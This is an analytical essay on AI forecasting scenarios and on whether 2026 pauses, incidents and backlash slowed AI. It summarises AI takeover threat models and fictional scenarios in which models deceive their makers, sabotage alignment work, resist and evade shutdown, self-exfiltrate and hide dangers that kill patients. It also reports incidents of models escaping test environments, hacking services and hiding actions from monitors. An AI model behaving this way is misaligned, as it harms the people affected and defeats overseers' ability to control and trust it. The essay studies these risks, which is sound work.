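- **Plan S:** Governments shut AI development down. The group is sympathetic but thinks such an agreement would be unstable and hard to win support for.

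Only Plan D closely resembles the path that leads to superintelligence in 2030. Plan B aims to buy time, and Plan S would delay superintelligence beyond 2040 if it held. Plan A's delay of roughly ten years is therefore relative to an unrestrained race. Its delay relative to whatever America would otherwise do is probably shorter, though it could still matter a great deal.

According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of Kokotajlo's interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the group's members put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. The remaining 80 to 95 percent includes an unrestrained race, but also Plans B, C and S, regulation by one country alone, and the possibility that AI improves more slowly than the group expects. Kokotajlo gives about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A goes ahead, but he considers every alternative worse.

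Some of the group's statements leave out the condition. Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, said in Axios' *First look* that "we're currently on track for this really scary status quo". He may be right, but a low chance for Plan A doesn't show that he is.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo separated conditional forecasts from his overall prediction. He thought AI systems would more likely than not turn on people "under current conditions". When asked whether researchers would solve alignment with enough time, he said they probably would if governments carried out Plan A really well. But his "all-things-considered view" was that "we are not going to solve these problems in time", a prediction that includes his doubts about governments as well as about the technology.

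Readers have struggled with the mixture. thezvi calls 2030 the authors' "current baseline or default scenario", which could mean a benchmark or an expectation. The researcher Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, complained that it was hard to tell which parts of the plan were goals and which were there for realism. Larsen pointed him to a supplement that separates them. Ngo also wanted to remove the dates so that people wouldn't fixate on 2040. thezvi replied that critics would ridicule a scenario without dates, which is probably true. But 2030 needs more explanation than 2040, because the plan's benefit depends on it.

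The review *Plan A by AI 2040* comes close to treating the recommendation as a forecast. It finds that the recommendation rests more on hopes for good policy than on predictions, but that its broad outlines resemble what the reviewer predicts "fairly competent governments would do". This is another conditional forecast, because it assumes that governments are fairly competent.

According to thezvi, the loudest objection to Plan A is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so there is nothing to slow down. thezvi thinks the objectors are wrong about this but agrees that anyone who believes it should oppose the plan. Alexander concedes the same point. He says the alternative to Plan A is a catastrophe in 2033, not "business-as-usual", but writes that if AI is merely on track for a few clever innovations in the 2040s, "then I'm wrong about everything". These sceptics dispute the baseline,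 so a better-designed treaty wouldn't change their minds.

### Cotra's racing companies

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra states her condition in the title of a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. "Transformative" AI would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra imagines a company that trains a model on a wide range of tasks by having people rate its work. She assumes, first, that this method keeps working until the model can do advanced research on its own. Second, she assumes that companies race to train the most powerful models they can, without pausing. Third, she assumes that their safety effort is "naive", meaning that they work hard on their models' everyday behaviour but take only basic and obvious steps to prevent a takeover.

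Cotra argues that the people who rate a model's work make mistakes, so they sometimes approve of work they wouldn't want if they knew everything. A model that understands how it is trained can score highest by doing whatever looks good to them, including deceiving them when that works better. Training therefore rewards apparent obedience, whatever the model's actual goals. Once companies have put many copies to work and people can no longer follow what they do, taking control may be the best way for the copies to achieve those goals. Cotra isn't certain of this, but it is her best guess at what will happen if nobody makes a specific effort to prevent it.

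The racing assumption leaves out restraint by companies and any law that would force them to pause, and the naive safety assumption leaves out serious technical work on preventing a takeover. A company could keep racing but abandon naive safety by testing its models much more thoroughly for deception. Cotra's conclusion would then no longer follow automatically, though it might still be true. Her essay can therefore support spending more on safety research as well as slowing down.

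Her essay is useful as a baseline for AI companies as a group. It is about what would happen without the precautions they could take. How likely they are to take those precautions is a separate question.

### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that focuses on the risk of human extinction from AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they call people losing control of AI "the *default* outcome" of building superintelligence in the near term, and they think it would probably end in extinction. Cotra's essay is one of five earlier works they cite for this broader claim. Two of the five, including Cotra's, have titles that begin with "Without".

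Cotra's default is what happens if companies take no specific countermeasures. Barnett and Scher believe the field is on track to build superintelligence with no robust way to control it, which amounts to predicting that adequate countermeasures will be missing. They may be right, but Cotra assumed this for the sake of argument, so her essay isn't evidence for it.

Barnett and Scher describe four ways governments could respond to advanced AI. The table gives their ratings of the risks in each. "Lock-in" means a harmful situation that becomes permanent, such as a worldwide dictatorship.

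| Scenario | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Regulate AI companies only lightly | High | High | Mid | Mid |
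| Threat of Sabotage | Slow one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Light-Touch is the scenario that leaves out strong government action, and Barnett and Scher call it similar to the current world, as of May 2025. They list "easy to implement (default)" among its advantages and "untenable" among its drawbacks. They haven't seen a credible account of how it could remain stable, and they expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. Light-Touch is therefore a current-policy baseline, although they expect the policy to change. It can still serve its purpose, as CBO's baseline can in the same circumstances.

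The phrase "default trajectory" is harder to interpret. Barnett and Scher open their summary by claiming that AI development is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction if it stays on this trajectory. The phrase could mean Light-Touch, in which case the claim is about a path they don't expect to last, or it could mean the most likely path, including how governments react, in which case the claim also depends on which reaction they expect.

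They partly resolve this by writing that the risk of catastrophe is unacceptably large both on the current trajectory and on some of its most likely variations, such as a US National Project. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both scenarios, lower if countries hold each other back through threats of sabotage, and lowest if countries agree to halt. Their warning therefore doesn't assume that governments do nothing, since it applies equally to a future in which the US government takes charge of AI and uses its power to go faster.

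## AI scenarios that include governments, the public and accidents

A scenario can describe protests, new laws and company pauses and still have a fixed outcome, if none of them slows AI down or changes who controls it. Governments act in such a scenario, so it isn't a no-policy baseline, but it assumes that their actions will be too weak, too late or aimed at something else. Readers can easily overlook that assumption. The assumption is unusually easy to find in AI 2027, because the story dates each reaction and describes what follows.

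### How the AI 2027 team wrote its two endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they write that they weren't aiming for any particular ending. In the first ending they finished, now called the race ending, humanity goes extinct. They added the slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted to show "a more hopeful way things could end".

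For the race ending, the team wrote what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they started from an outcome in which people stay in control of AI and asked what would most likely lead there from the same branching point. The race ending is therefore a forecast, while the slowdown ending is closer to the most likely route to a good outcome. Comparing the two to estimate the effect of slowing down will probably give too large an estimate, because the company in the story could also slow down and still fail to fix its AI, and the team wrote no ending for that case.

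They describe the work as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and don't endorse many of the choices in either ending, although they think slowing down is better than racing. They made their recommendation a year later, in Plan A.

The scenario's goal of predictive accuracy applies more to the order of events than to the dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the five authors, suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly that events would move more slowly in four futures out of five. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it plausible that this could take up to five times as long. If it took five years, Americans would vote in a presidential election and a midterm election before it was over, whereas in the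 story a committee of ten makes the most important decision in a single month.

### Reactions that leave the leader alone

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company representing the leading American AI developer. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain's models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, do more and more of the work of building their successors.

In late 2026, AI has begun to take jobs, and 10,000 people protest against it in Washington. The stock market has risen 30 percent that year, and the Defense Department is quietly expanding its contracts with OpenBrain. The protest has no effect on later events in the story.

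In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to break into servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. The company "responsibly" keeps the model from the public, and AI 2027 puts that word in quotation marks. This restraint doesn't slow development, because OpenBrain wanted the model for its own research anyway. The secrecy probably delays the backlash too, since hardly anyone outside the company knows what its AI can do.

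In February, an official gives the President a list of options that runs from "business-as-usual", meaning no change in the government's relationship with OpenBrain, to full nationalisation. The President takes the advice of technology executives and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. Chinese spies then steal Agent-2. In response, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do no serious immediate damage. After the theft, both governments are more determined to race.

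By July, the other American AI companies have fallen behind and ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but they are too late because the President already supports it. OpenBrain then releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, although an outside evaluator who retrained it on biological weapons data found that it could give amateurs alarmingly good instructions for making such weapons. OpenBrain's protections hold as long as the model runs on the company's servers. Sixty percent of Americans now disapprove of OpenBrain and 25 percent approve.

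In August, the White House knows that AI is unpopular, but it is more afraid of losing to China. It offers job training and unemployment insurance and focuses on the AI race. Chinese proposals for an arms control treaty do not lead to an agreement.

In September, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4, its model that is better than any human at AI research, is working against the company. Copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added to them, as if they had been sabotaging the work. Tools that read the model's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover that are unrelated to its work. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the managers hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

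A whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times* in October, and the backlash is huge. Congress issues subpoenas, 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and foreign governments from Europe to India demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company managers to run OpenBrain jointly. It also considers replacing the chief executive but gives up the idea after employees protest.

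Governments act throughout this story, but until October almost everything they do protects the leading company's secrets, hurts its foreign rival or compensates the public. This is partly because Kokotajlo and colleagues expect fear of China to outweigh fear of AI. It is also because the important AI systems, Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4, never go on sale, so laws about products would hardly affect them. A law about what companies may train or use internally could affect them, but the scenario assumes that Congress doesn't pass one in time.

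### One vote and a delay of four months

The committee has to decide whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and in the race ending it votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. In November, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI, and the American public mostly favours talks, but the President sees no reason to stop while America is winning. By then Agent-5 knows what kind of evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure that none appears. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

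In Kokotajlo and colleagues' slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, "due to the immense public pressure" and its own fears. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question isolated copies about the same research, and the copies contradict one another. The contradictions convince the managers to shut Agent-4 down and train a replacement whose reasoning people can read. The replacement speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

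To protect America's lead, the President then uses the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry for national defence, to close the AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, and its share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 percent. China again wants a mutual slowdown, but again none happens. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028.

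The vote therefore delays superintelligence by only four months. It has a much bigger effect on who is in control afterwards, since people survive and a small group of executives and officials directs the AI. In AI 2027, then, a backlash can decide whether humanity survives. Anyone who cites the story as a picture of what happens if nobody intervenes has misread it, because the President takes over most of the industry in the better ending.

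The protests, subpoenas and foreign demands are the same in both endings until the vote. Public pressure succeeds in one ending and fails in the other because two committee members vote differently. This is a reasonable way to show that the outcome could go either way, but readers can't learn from it how strong a backlash would have to be to stop OpenBrain, or whether a larger protest in 2026 would have helped.

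The slowdown ending also assumes that no presidential candidate promises to halt AI, an assumption that gets less attention than the vote. By March 2028, AI is the first thing on voters' minds and most of them want it to stop, but every candidate promises some mixture of winning the race with China and staying safe. With an industry this unpopular, one might expect at least one serious candidate to promise a halt. The team seems to have moved in this direction since, because Plan A has candidates competing with bold proposals on AI in the same election.

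### Four deaths and a presidential order

A later AI Futures Project story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), has much stronger reactions. It starts from a version of AI 2027 in which two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. A hospital network asks a model from one of these competitors, NeuroMorph, to update the software that dispenses medication. To make the program faster, the model removes a safety check that rarely matters, and four patients in intensive care die of overdoses. According to the company's logs, the model knew about the danger and didn't tell the engineers.

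AI 2027 has no accident of this kind. In its race ending, people stop listening to those who warned about AI-made bioweapons and market crashes because none of the warnings came true. In this scenario, the deaths lead to protests in several states, and NeuroMorph withdraws the model. Congress passes a long-debated bill that requires AI companies to give their leading models to the Department of Energy for security tests, and it authorises $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

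NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4 to 9 percent. It deploys its next model internally without being sure the problem is gone, because OpenBrain's lead is growing. The accident has changed the law and the company's budget, but the race continues at about the same speed.

The strongest reaction comes in October 2027, after the leak about Agent-4. The President orders OpenBrain and its remaining rival to let their AI systems test each other. Experts study the results and conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy. But Agent-4 had foreseen this and had let Chinese hackers steal a copy weeks earlier. DeepCent is unsure whether it can trust the copy and freezes it too, but by then the copy has helped make DeepCent's own model nearly as capable. America falls behind China for the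 first time, so the President moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to OpenBrain's remaining rival and tells that company to catch up.

The AI Futures Project lists a somewhat more competent US government among its minor changes to AI 2027, but the change seems larger than that, since this government passes a safety law and switches off the world's best AI system within six months. The reactions still fail to stop the race, because the shutdown can't undo the help that a rival has already had from the stolen copy or reach the copies that Agent-4 secretly sends from DeepCent to computers around the world. This is a better argument for expecting weak effects than the 6–4 vote, because it explains how even a determined government could fail. But it depends on Agent-4 being capable enough to arrange its own theft, and a government that reacted a year earlier would face a less capable system.

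### The state takes over, or the state regulates as usual

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treated government action as the default in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that AI could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027 and that the US government would run some kind of national project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He found it absurd to think a government would leave such a powerful technology to a start-up. He expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with its largest contractors rather than formal nationalisation.

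In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the US government intervenes on a huge scale, mostly to protect the technology from theft and build it before China does. He allows that a comfortable lead would let the US spend some time on safety. The project could still make AI arrive sooner than it would with private companies alone, so a baseline that includes a strong government response doesn't necessarily have slower AI progress. If the government will take over anyway, campaigners for such a project can claim credit only for making it happen earlier or with better planning.

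AI 2027 has a milder version of the same idea. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, the US government starts to take AI seriously in early 2027 and makes the AI companies into something like defence contractors. The US and China then automate their economies "over public objections".

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a future in which governments and institutions slow AI down by working as they usually do. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. They expect this slow pace mainly because better AI methods must first be turned into useful products, and then organisations, laws and habits have to adapt, which happens at human speed. Safety rules slow adoption further in dangerous uses such as medicine. The delay comes from thousands of ordinary decisions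 by hospitals, regulators, insurers and managers, and does not require a dramatic backlash.

Narayanan and Kapoor present their view that AI is a normal technology as a description of today's AI, a prediction and a recommendation. Their default path therefore includes regulation, and a government that abolished safety rules would be departing from that path. But it is hard to tell how much of this regulation they expect and how much they hope for. This matters for forecasting, because the slow path they describe is less certain if it relies on governments taking good advice.

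Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with AI 2027 largely about where the decisive progress happens. Hospitals and insurers can delay an AI doctor, but not Agent-4, which does research only for the company that built it. If automated research inside one company can produce superintelligence, most of what ordinarily slows AI's effects would come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it can, partly because AI systems also need experience of the real world to become capable in it. Evidence that hospitals adopt AI slowly would support their view of the economy, but it wouldn't settle whether research inside one company can produce superintelligence.

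Another approach is to put different reactions into different scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that calls business as usual impossible, published five futures in 2025, including Arms Race, in which states compete over AI, and Diplomacy, in which they cooperate. With separate scenarios, the think tank doesn't have to decide in a single story whether governments would succeed. But this also leaves open how likely cooperation is, which officials would want to know.

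### Feedback that slows things down

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) criticises a different group of scenarios, in which people lose control of AI gradually. The paper concentrates on two from 2025. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, accumulate until society collapses. In the scenario by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests.

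His main objection is that both contain only feedback that makes matters worse. For example, AI weakens trust, which weakens institutions, which then fail to control AI. Both leave out feedback in which growing harm leads to more effort to reduce it. People notice what is happening to them, argue about it, organise, and sometimes change course. Jedlička calls it implausible that societies would not reflect on such changes as they happened.

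Ishizaki and Sugiyama openly acknowledge the same omission in their model, also from 2025. In the model, AI systems improve themselves until they reach a technological singularity, the point at which progress becomes too fast for people to follow. Jedlička quotes their admission that it assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. The model therefore estimates a technically feasible pace, and he is right that it would make a poor prediction.

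He describes several ways in which society could push back. Beliefs about AI can matter as much as its real effects. A bank can fail because customers wrongly believe it is failing and withdraw their money, and workers who blame AI for layoffs may similarly fight it whether or not it caused them. People who lose their jobs or their independence can organise, and many of those now at risk are skilled professionals who may be good at organising. Countries with different institutions will adopt AI at different speeds. Even close relationships with AI could split society, because some people would grow attached to their AI companions while others would resent being guided or watched.

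The historical examples are good evidence that people resist disruptive technology, but weak evidence that resistance stops it. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

His railway example shows politics permanently changing a technology. American railways used more than twenty incompatible track widths before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. No engineer could have predicted that from trends in railway building. The war influenced the choice of width but didn't stop the railways. Reactions to AI might likewise decide who builds it and under what rules without preventing superintelligence.

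Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they assume that security forces equipped with AI would keep a revolution from succeeding. Jedlička fairly objects that they treat the subject only in passing. Still, their assumption is a reason to expect revolt to fail as a corrective just when people need it, and his examples all come from times when the authorities depended on human soldiers and police.

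His own proposal is a "social singularity", a break in how society behaves that comes from expecting superhuman AI rather than from having it. Political upheaval can then come before the technology, reversing the usual order, and the technology may never arrive. A forecast of superintelligence could turn out wrong because it frightened enough people into preventing superintelligence.

Kokotajlo and colleagues want AI 2027 to be accurate, but they also hope to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures", and these aims can conflict. If a government alarmed by the story stopped the real companies that OpenBrain represents, the prediction would fail because the warning had worked. Anyone scoring the story would have to separate its technical forecasts from its political ones.

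Jedlička acknowledges that backlash may fail, since governments may ignore the warnings and a failed revolt can strengthen those in power for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, because the fact that societies have often corrected course in time doesn't guarantee they will do so with systems cleverer than they are. He exempts AI 2027 from much of his criticism and thinks its arms race between America and China may be closer to reality, though alliances could shift suddenly. The story contains conflict, but most of its feedback pushes towards going faster, and the main exception is the committee's vote to slow down.

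### Which reactions can change the outcome

The table shows the role of four reactions that might act as brakes on AI (regulation, backlash, incidents and company restraint) in scenarios with and without policy. "No effect" means the reaction occurs but neither slows AI much nor changes who ends up in control. "Can change it" means the reaction slows AI considerably or changes who ends up in control. "Absent" means the reaction has no role in the scenario.

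| Scenario | Regulation or state control | Backlash | Incidents | Company restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A's date of 2030 for superintelligence | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Cotra's racing companies | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AI Scenarios 2030 | Absent for Britain, present elsewhere | No effect | No effect | Absent |
| Situational Awareness | Can change it | Absent | Absent | Absent |
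| AI 2027, race ending | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Can change it | Can change it | No effect | Can change it |
| AI as Normal Technology | Can change it | No effect | Can change it | Can change it |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Aschenbrenner expects that frightening demonstrations of AI capabilities will alarm Washington, and these could count as incidents. The main incident in AI 2027, the theft of Agent-2, does affect events, but by making both countries race harder. The hospital story isn't in the table because its timetable was fixed in advance, so no reaction in the story could change the dates. The Centre for Future Generations and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute vary what governments do from one scenario to the next, and a single row would hide these differences.

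Leaving a government or public reaction out of a scenario ("absent") and including one that fails ("no effect") lead to the same result. A writer only has to acknowledge the omission, but a failed reaction is a claim about politics, and readers can ask for the reasons behind it. AI 2027 gives several, including fear of China and the secrecy around Agent-4.

### Does adding reactions make a story arbitrary?

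Government and public reactions are harder to forecast than AI progress. Forecasters have years of data on chips, spending and test scores, but no record of how Congress behaves when an AI has deceived its makers. Each reaction in a scenario adds a guess, and an author can choose guesses that lead to a preferred ending. For example, an author can have a well-timed accident lead to a treaty, or two more votes on a committee lead to extinction. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their forecasts up to 2026 rest largely on extending straight lines, and that what follows is much less predictable.

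But leaving reactions out is also a guess about each of them. Suppose that the path to superintelligence passes ten points at which a government, the public or a company might react strongly enough to matter. At each point the chance is only 20 percent, and what happens at one point doesn't affect the others. The chance that nobody reacts at any of them is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percent. A story with a reaction at one particular point, and at no other, has a chance of 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or less than 3 percent. The story without reactions is therefore the likeliest of all the complete stories one could write, and it is still wrong about 89 percent of the time.

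Anyone who builds a scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, as the AI 2027 team did, can go wrong by picking the most likely event each time. In a ten-step scenario, this produces a path in which nobody does much, even if a strong reaction somewhere along the way is nearly certain. The author can correct for this by estimating how many surprises a path of that length usually contains and including about that many, although nobody can know which ones will occur. The near-certainty of a reaction assumes that the steps are independent. If a complacent government would ignore every warning and an alert one would respond to all of them, the chance that nobody reacts could be as high as 80 percent.

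Authors can also limit the arbitrariness by changing only a few things at a time. The hospital story keeps the dates from AI 2027 and changes two main assumptions, the number of close competitors and whether Agent-4 resists its shutdown. The AI Futures Project explains that changing too much at once would muddy the analysis. This makes the comparison cleaner, though the story also has easier alignment and a more competent government. Because the dates stay the same, the story can't show whether four deaths in a hospital would delay superintelligence.

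Tabletop exercises also help, because the author no longer decides every move alone. Kokotajlo and colleagues also offered prizes for rival scenarios and invited readers to branch off wherever they think the story first goes wrong. Readers can do this because the story is detailed. A critic who thinks that Congress would act in July 2027 can point to that month and explain why, which they couldn't do with a growth curve that leaves Congress out.

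There is still no rule for when a reaction succeeds. Jedlička acknowledges that he offers no systematic procedure for building scenarios, and suggests that later research could specify the conditions under which each social mechanism becomes decisive. An author could state such a condition before writing the ending, for example that Congress passes a binding law within a year if an AI system causes more than a given number of deaths, and then check it against past disasters in medicine, aviation or nuclear power. The condition might be wrong, but stating it first would keep the author from adjusting it to suit the ending.

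## Whether restraint, incidents and backlash slowed AI in 2026

A forecaster who leaves out governments, companies and the public assumes either that nobody will react to advanced AI or that the reactions won't matter. The first assumption proved wrong in 2026. AI systems broke out of the environments where companies were testing them, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their work, and more than a thousand people at the leading companies asked the US government to help slow the field down. It is harder to tell whether these reactions mattered. Most of the pauses lasted days or weeks, the companies decided for themselves when to end them, and the usual measures of AI progress are too imprecise to show such short delays.

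### OpenAI stops and restarts

In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI wrote in August that it had immediately paused research in which its most advanced models could execute code. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release. The company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, it had resumed some smaller training runs, but its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

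In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The company then used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences, fixed the flaws they found, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted eleven days at most.

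On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI described the cost of the summer's security work as "great", but the work was incomplete. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

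### Anthropic drops a promise and then delays a model

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it weakened that policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Anthropic was more cautious over the rest of the year than its new policy required. It withheld its Mythos model from general release from February to June. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. In July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. By the end of August it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

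Anthropic's most expensive decision was to delay pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of 30 November that the next generation of models needed better security and alignment than Anthropic could then provide. The company therefore moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted this. He also announced that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

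The table lists the main cases of restraint at the two companies.

| Company | What it held back | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | About four months |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Summer, announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | At least ten days |
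| Anthropic | Some risky training environments | Summer, announced 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Late September to 1 October | Eleven days at most |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | No end date announced |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January 2027 | At least six weeks |

Two of the seven rows concern releases, which affect the pace of AI less than they seem to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that holding a finished model back for testing doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, because the developer can keep building on it. Similarly, in AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its best models from the public and uses them for its own research.

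Outsiders also have little means of checking the delay that matters most. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because its October stock market prospectus disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic meanwhile kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of Amodei's announcement. Index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but they evidently didn't panic.

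Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, made a related complaint to Fortune (2026) after the summer's pauses. He called the changes a good first step but said the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Ad hoc pauses are harder to build into a baseline than a known rule, such as a mandatory waiting period, because forecasters can only guess how often companies will pause and for how long.

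Neither the promise Anthropic dropped in February nor the softer one that replaced it would have been a good guide to what the company did in November, when by Amodei's own account American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. Still, a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though Amodei wants it to go slower. He also concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field by being ahead. Any estimate of how much Anthropic's restraint slowed AI would have to subtract that effect, which nobody has measured.

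### An industry asks for rules and a president declines

Much of the pressure for a slowdown in 2026 came from the people building AI. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading companies, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown. Critics accused the signers of trying to capture their regulators and of being naive about China, and asked why the industry needed the government's help to stop work it could stop by itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in all of these criticisms.

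One answer to the last criticism is that a single company's pause gains little time while close rivals carry on. The longest training pauses of 2026 didn't overlap, because OpenAI had resumed training at least a month before Anthropic put off its next model. Companies that want to pause at the same time need an agreement or a law.

By September, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the whole field to improve its models more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, OpenAI's leaders argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that they also proposed shared safety standards that would tighten as models become more powerful.

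President Trump took the opposite view, vowing on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (2026). Amodei sees some value in it because it recommends steps like one Anthropic had already taken, giving independent evaluators roughly the access employees have. He also welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. Neither the accord nor the hotline limits how fast a company may train its next model.

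Congress had not limited it either. At the end of November, Amodei was still outlining what a federal law on frontier AI might contain. According to Lotz, the states had led on AI regulation so far, and politicians in Washington were arguing about whether federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, despite calling Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Lotz adds that calls for new restrictions were growing and that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift, so the lack of federal limits in 2026 is weak evidence about whether there will be any in 2027.

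The European Union tightened some of its AI rules and loosened others in the summer of 2026. Under the AI Act as adopted, the European Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. But an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed the duties on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A current-policy baseline for Europe written in June with the original deadlines would have needed revising within weeks because it included too much regulation.

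### What two weeks are worth

The obvious way to check whether any of this slowed AI is to look at how fast models improved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Its later analysis put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

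OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of roughly 16 points a year. On this index, progress during the year of pauses looks as fast as in the years before.

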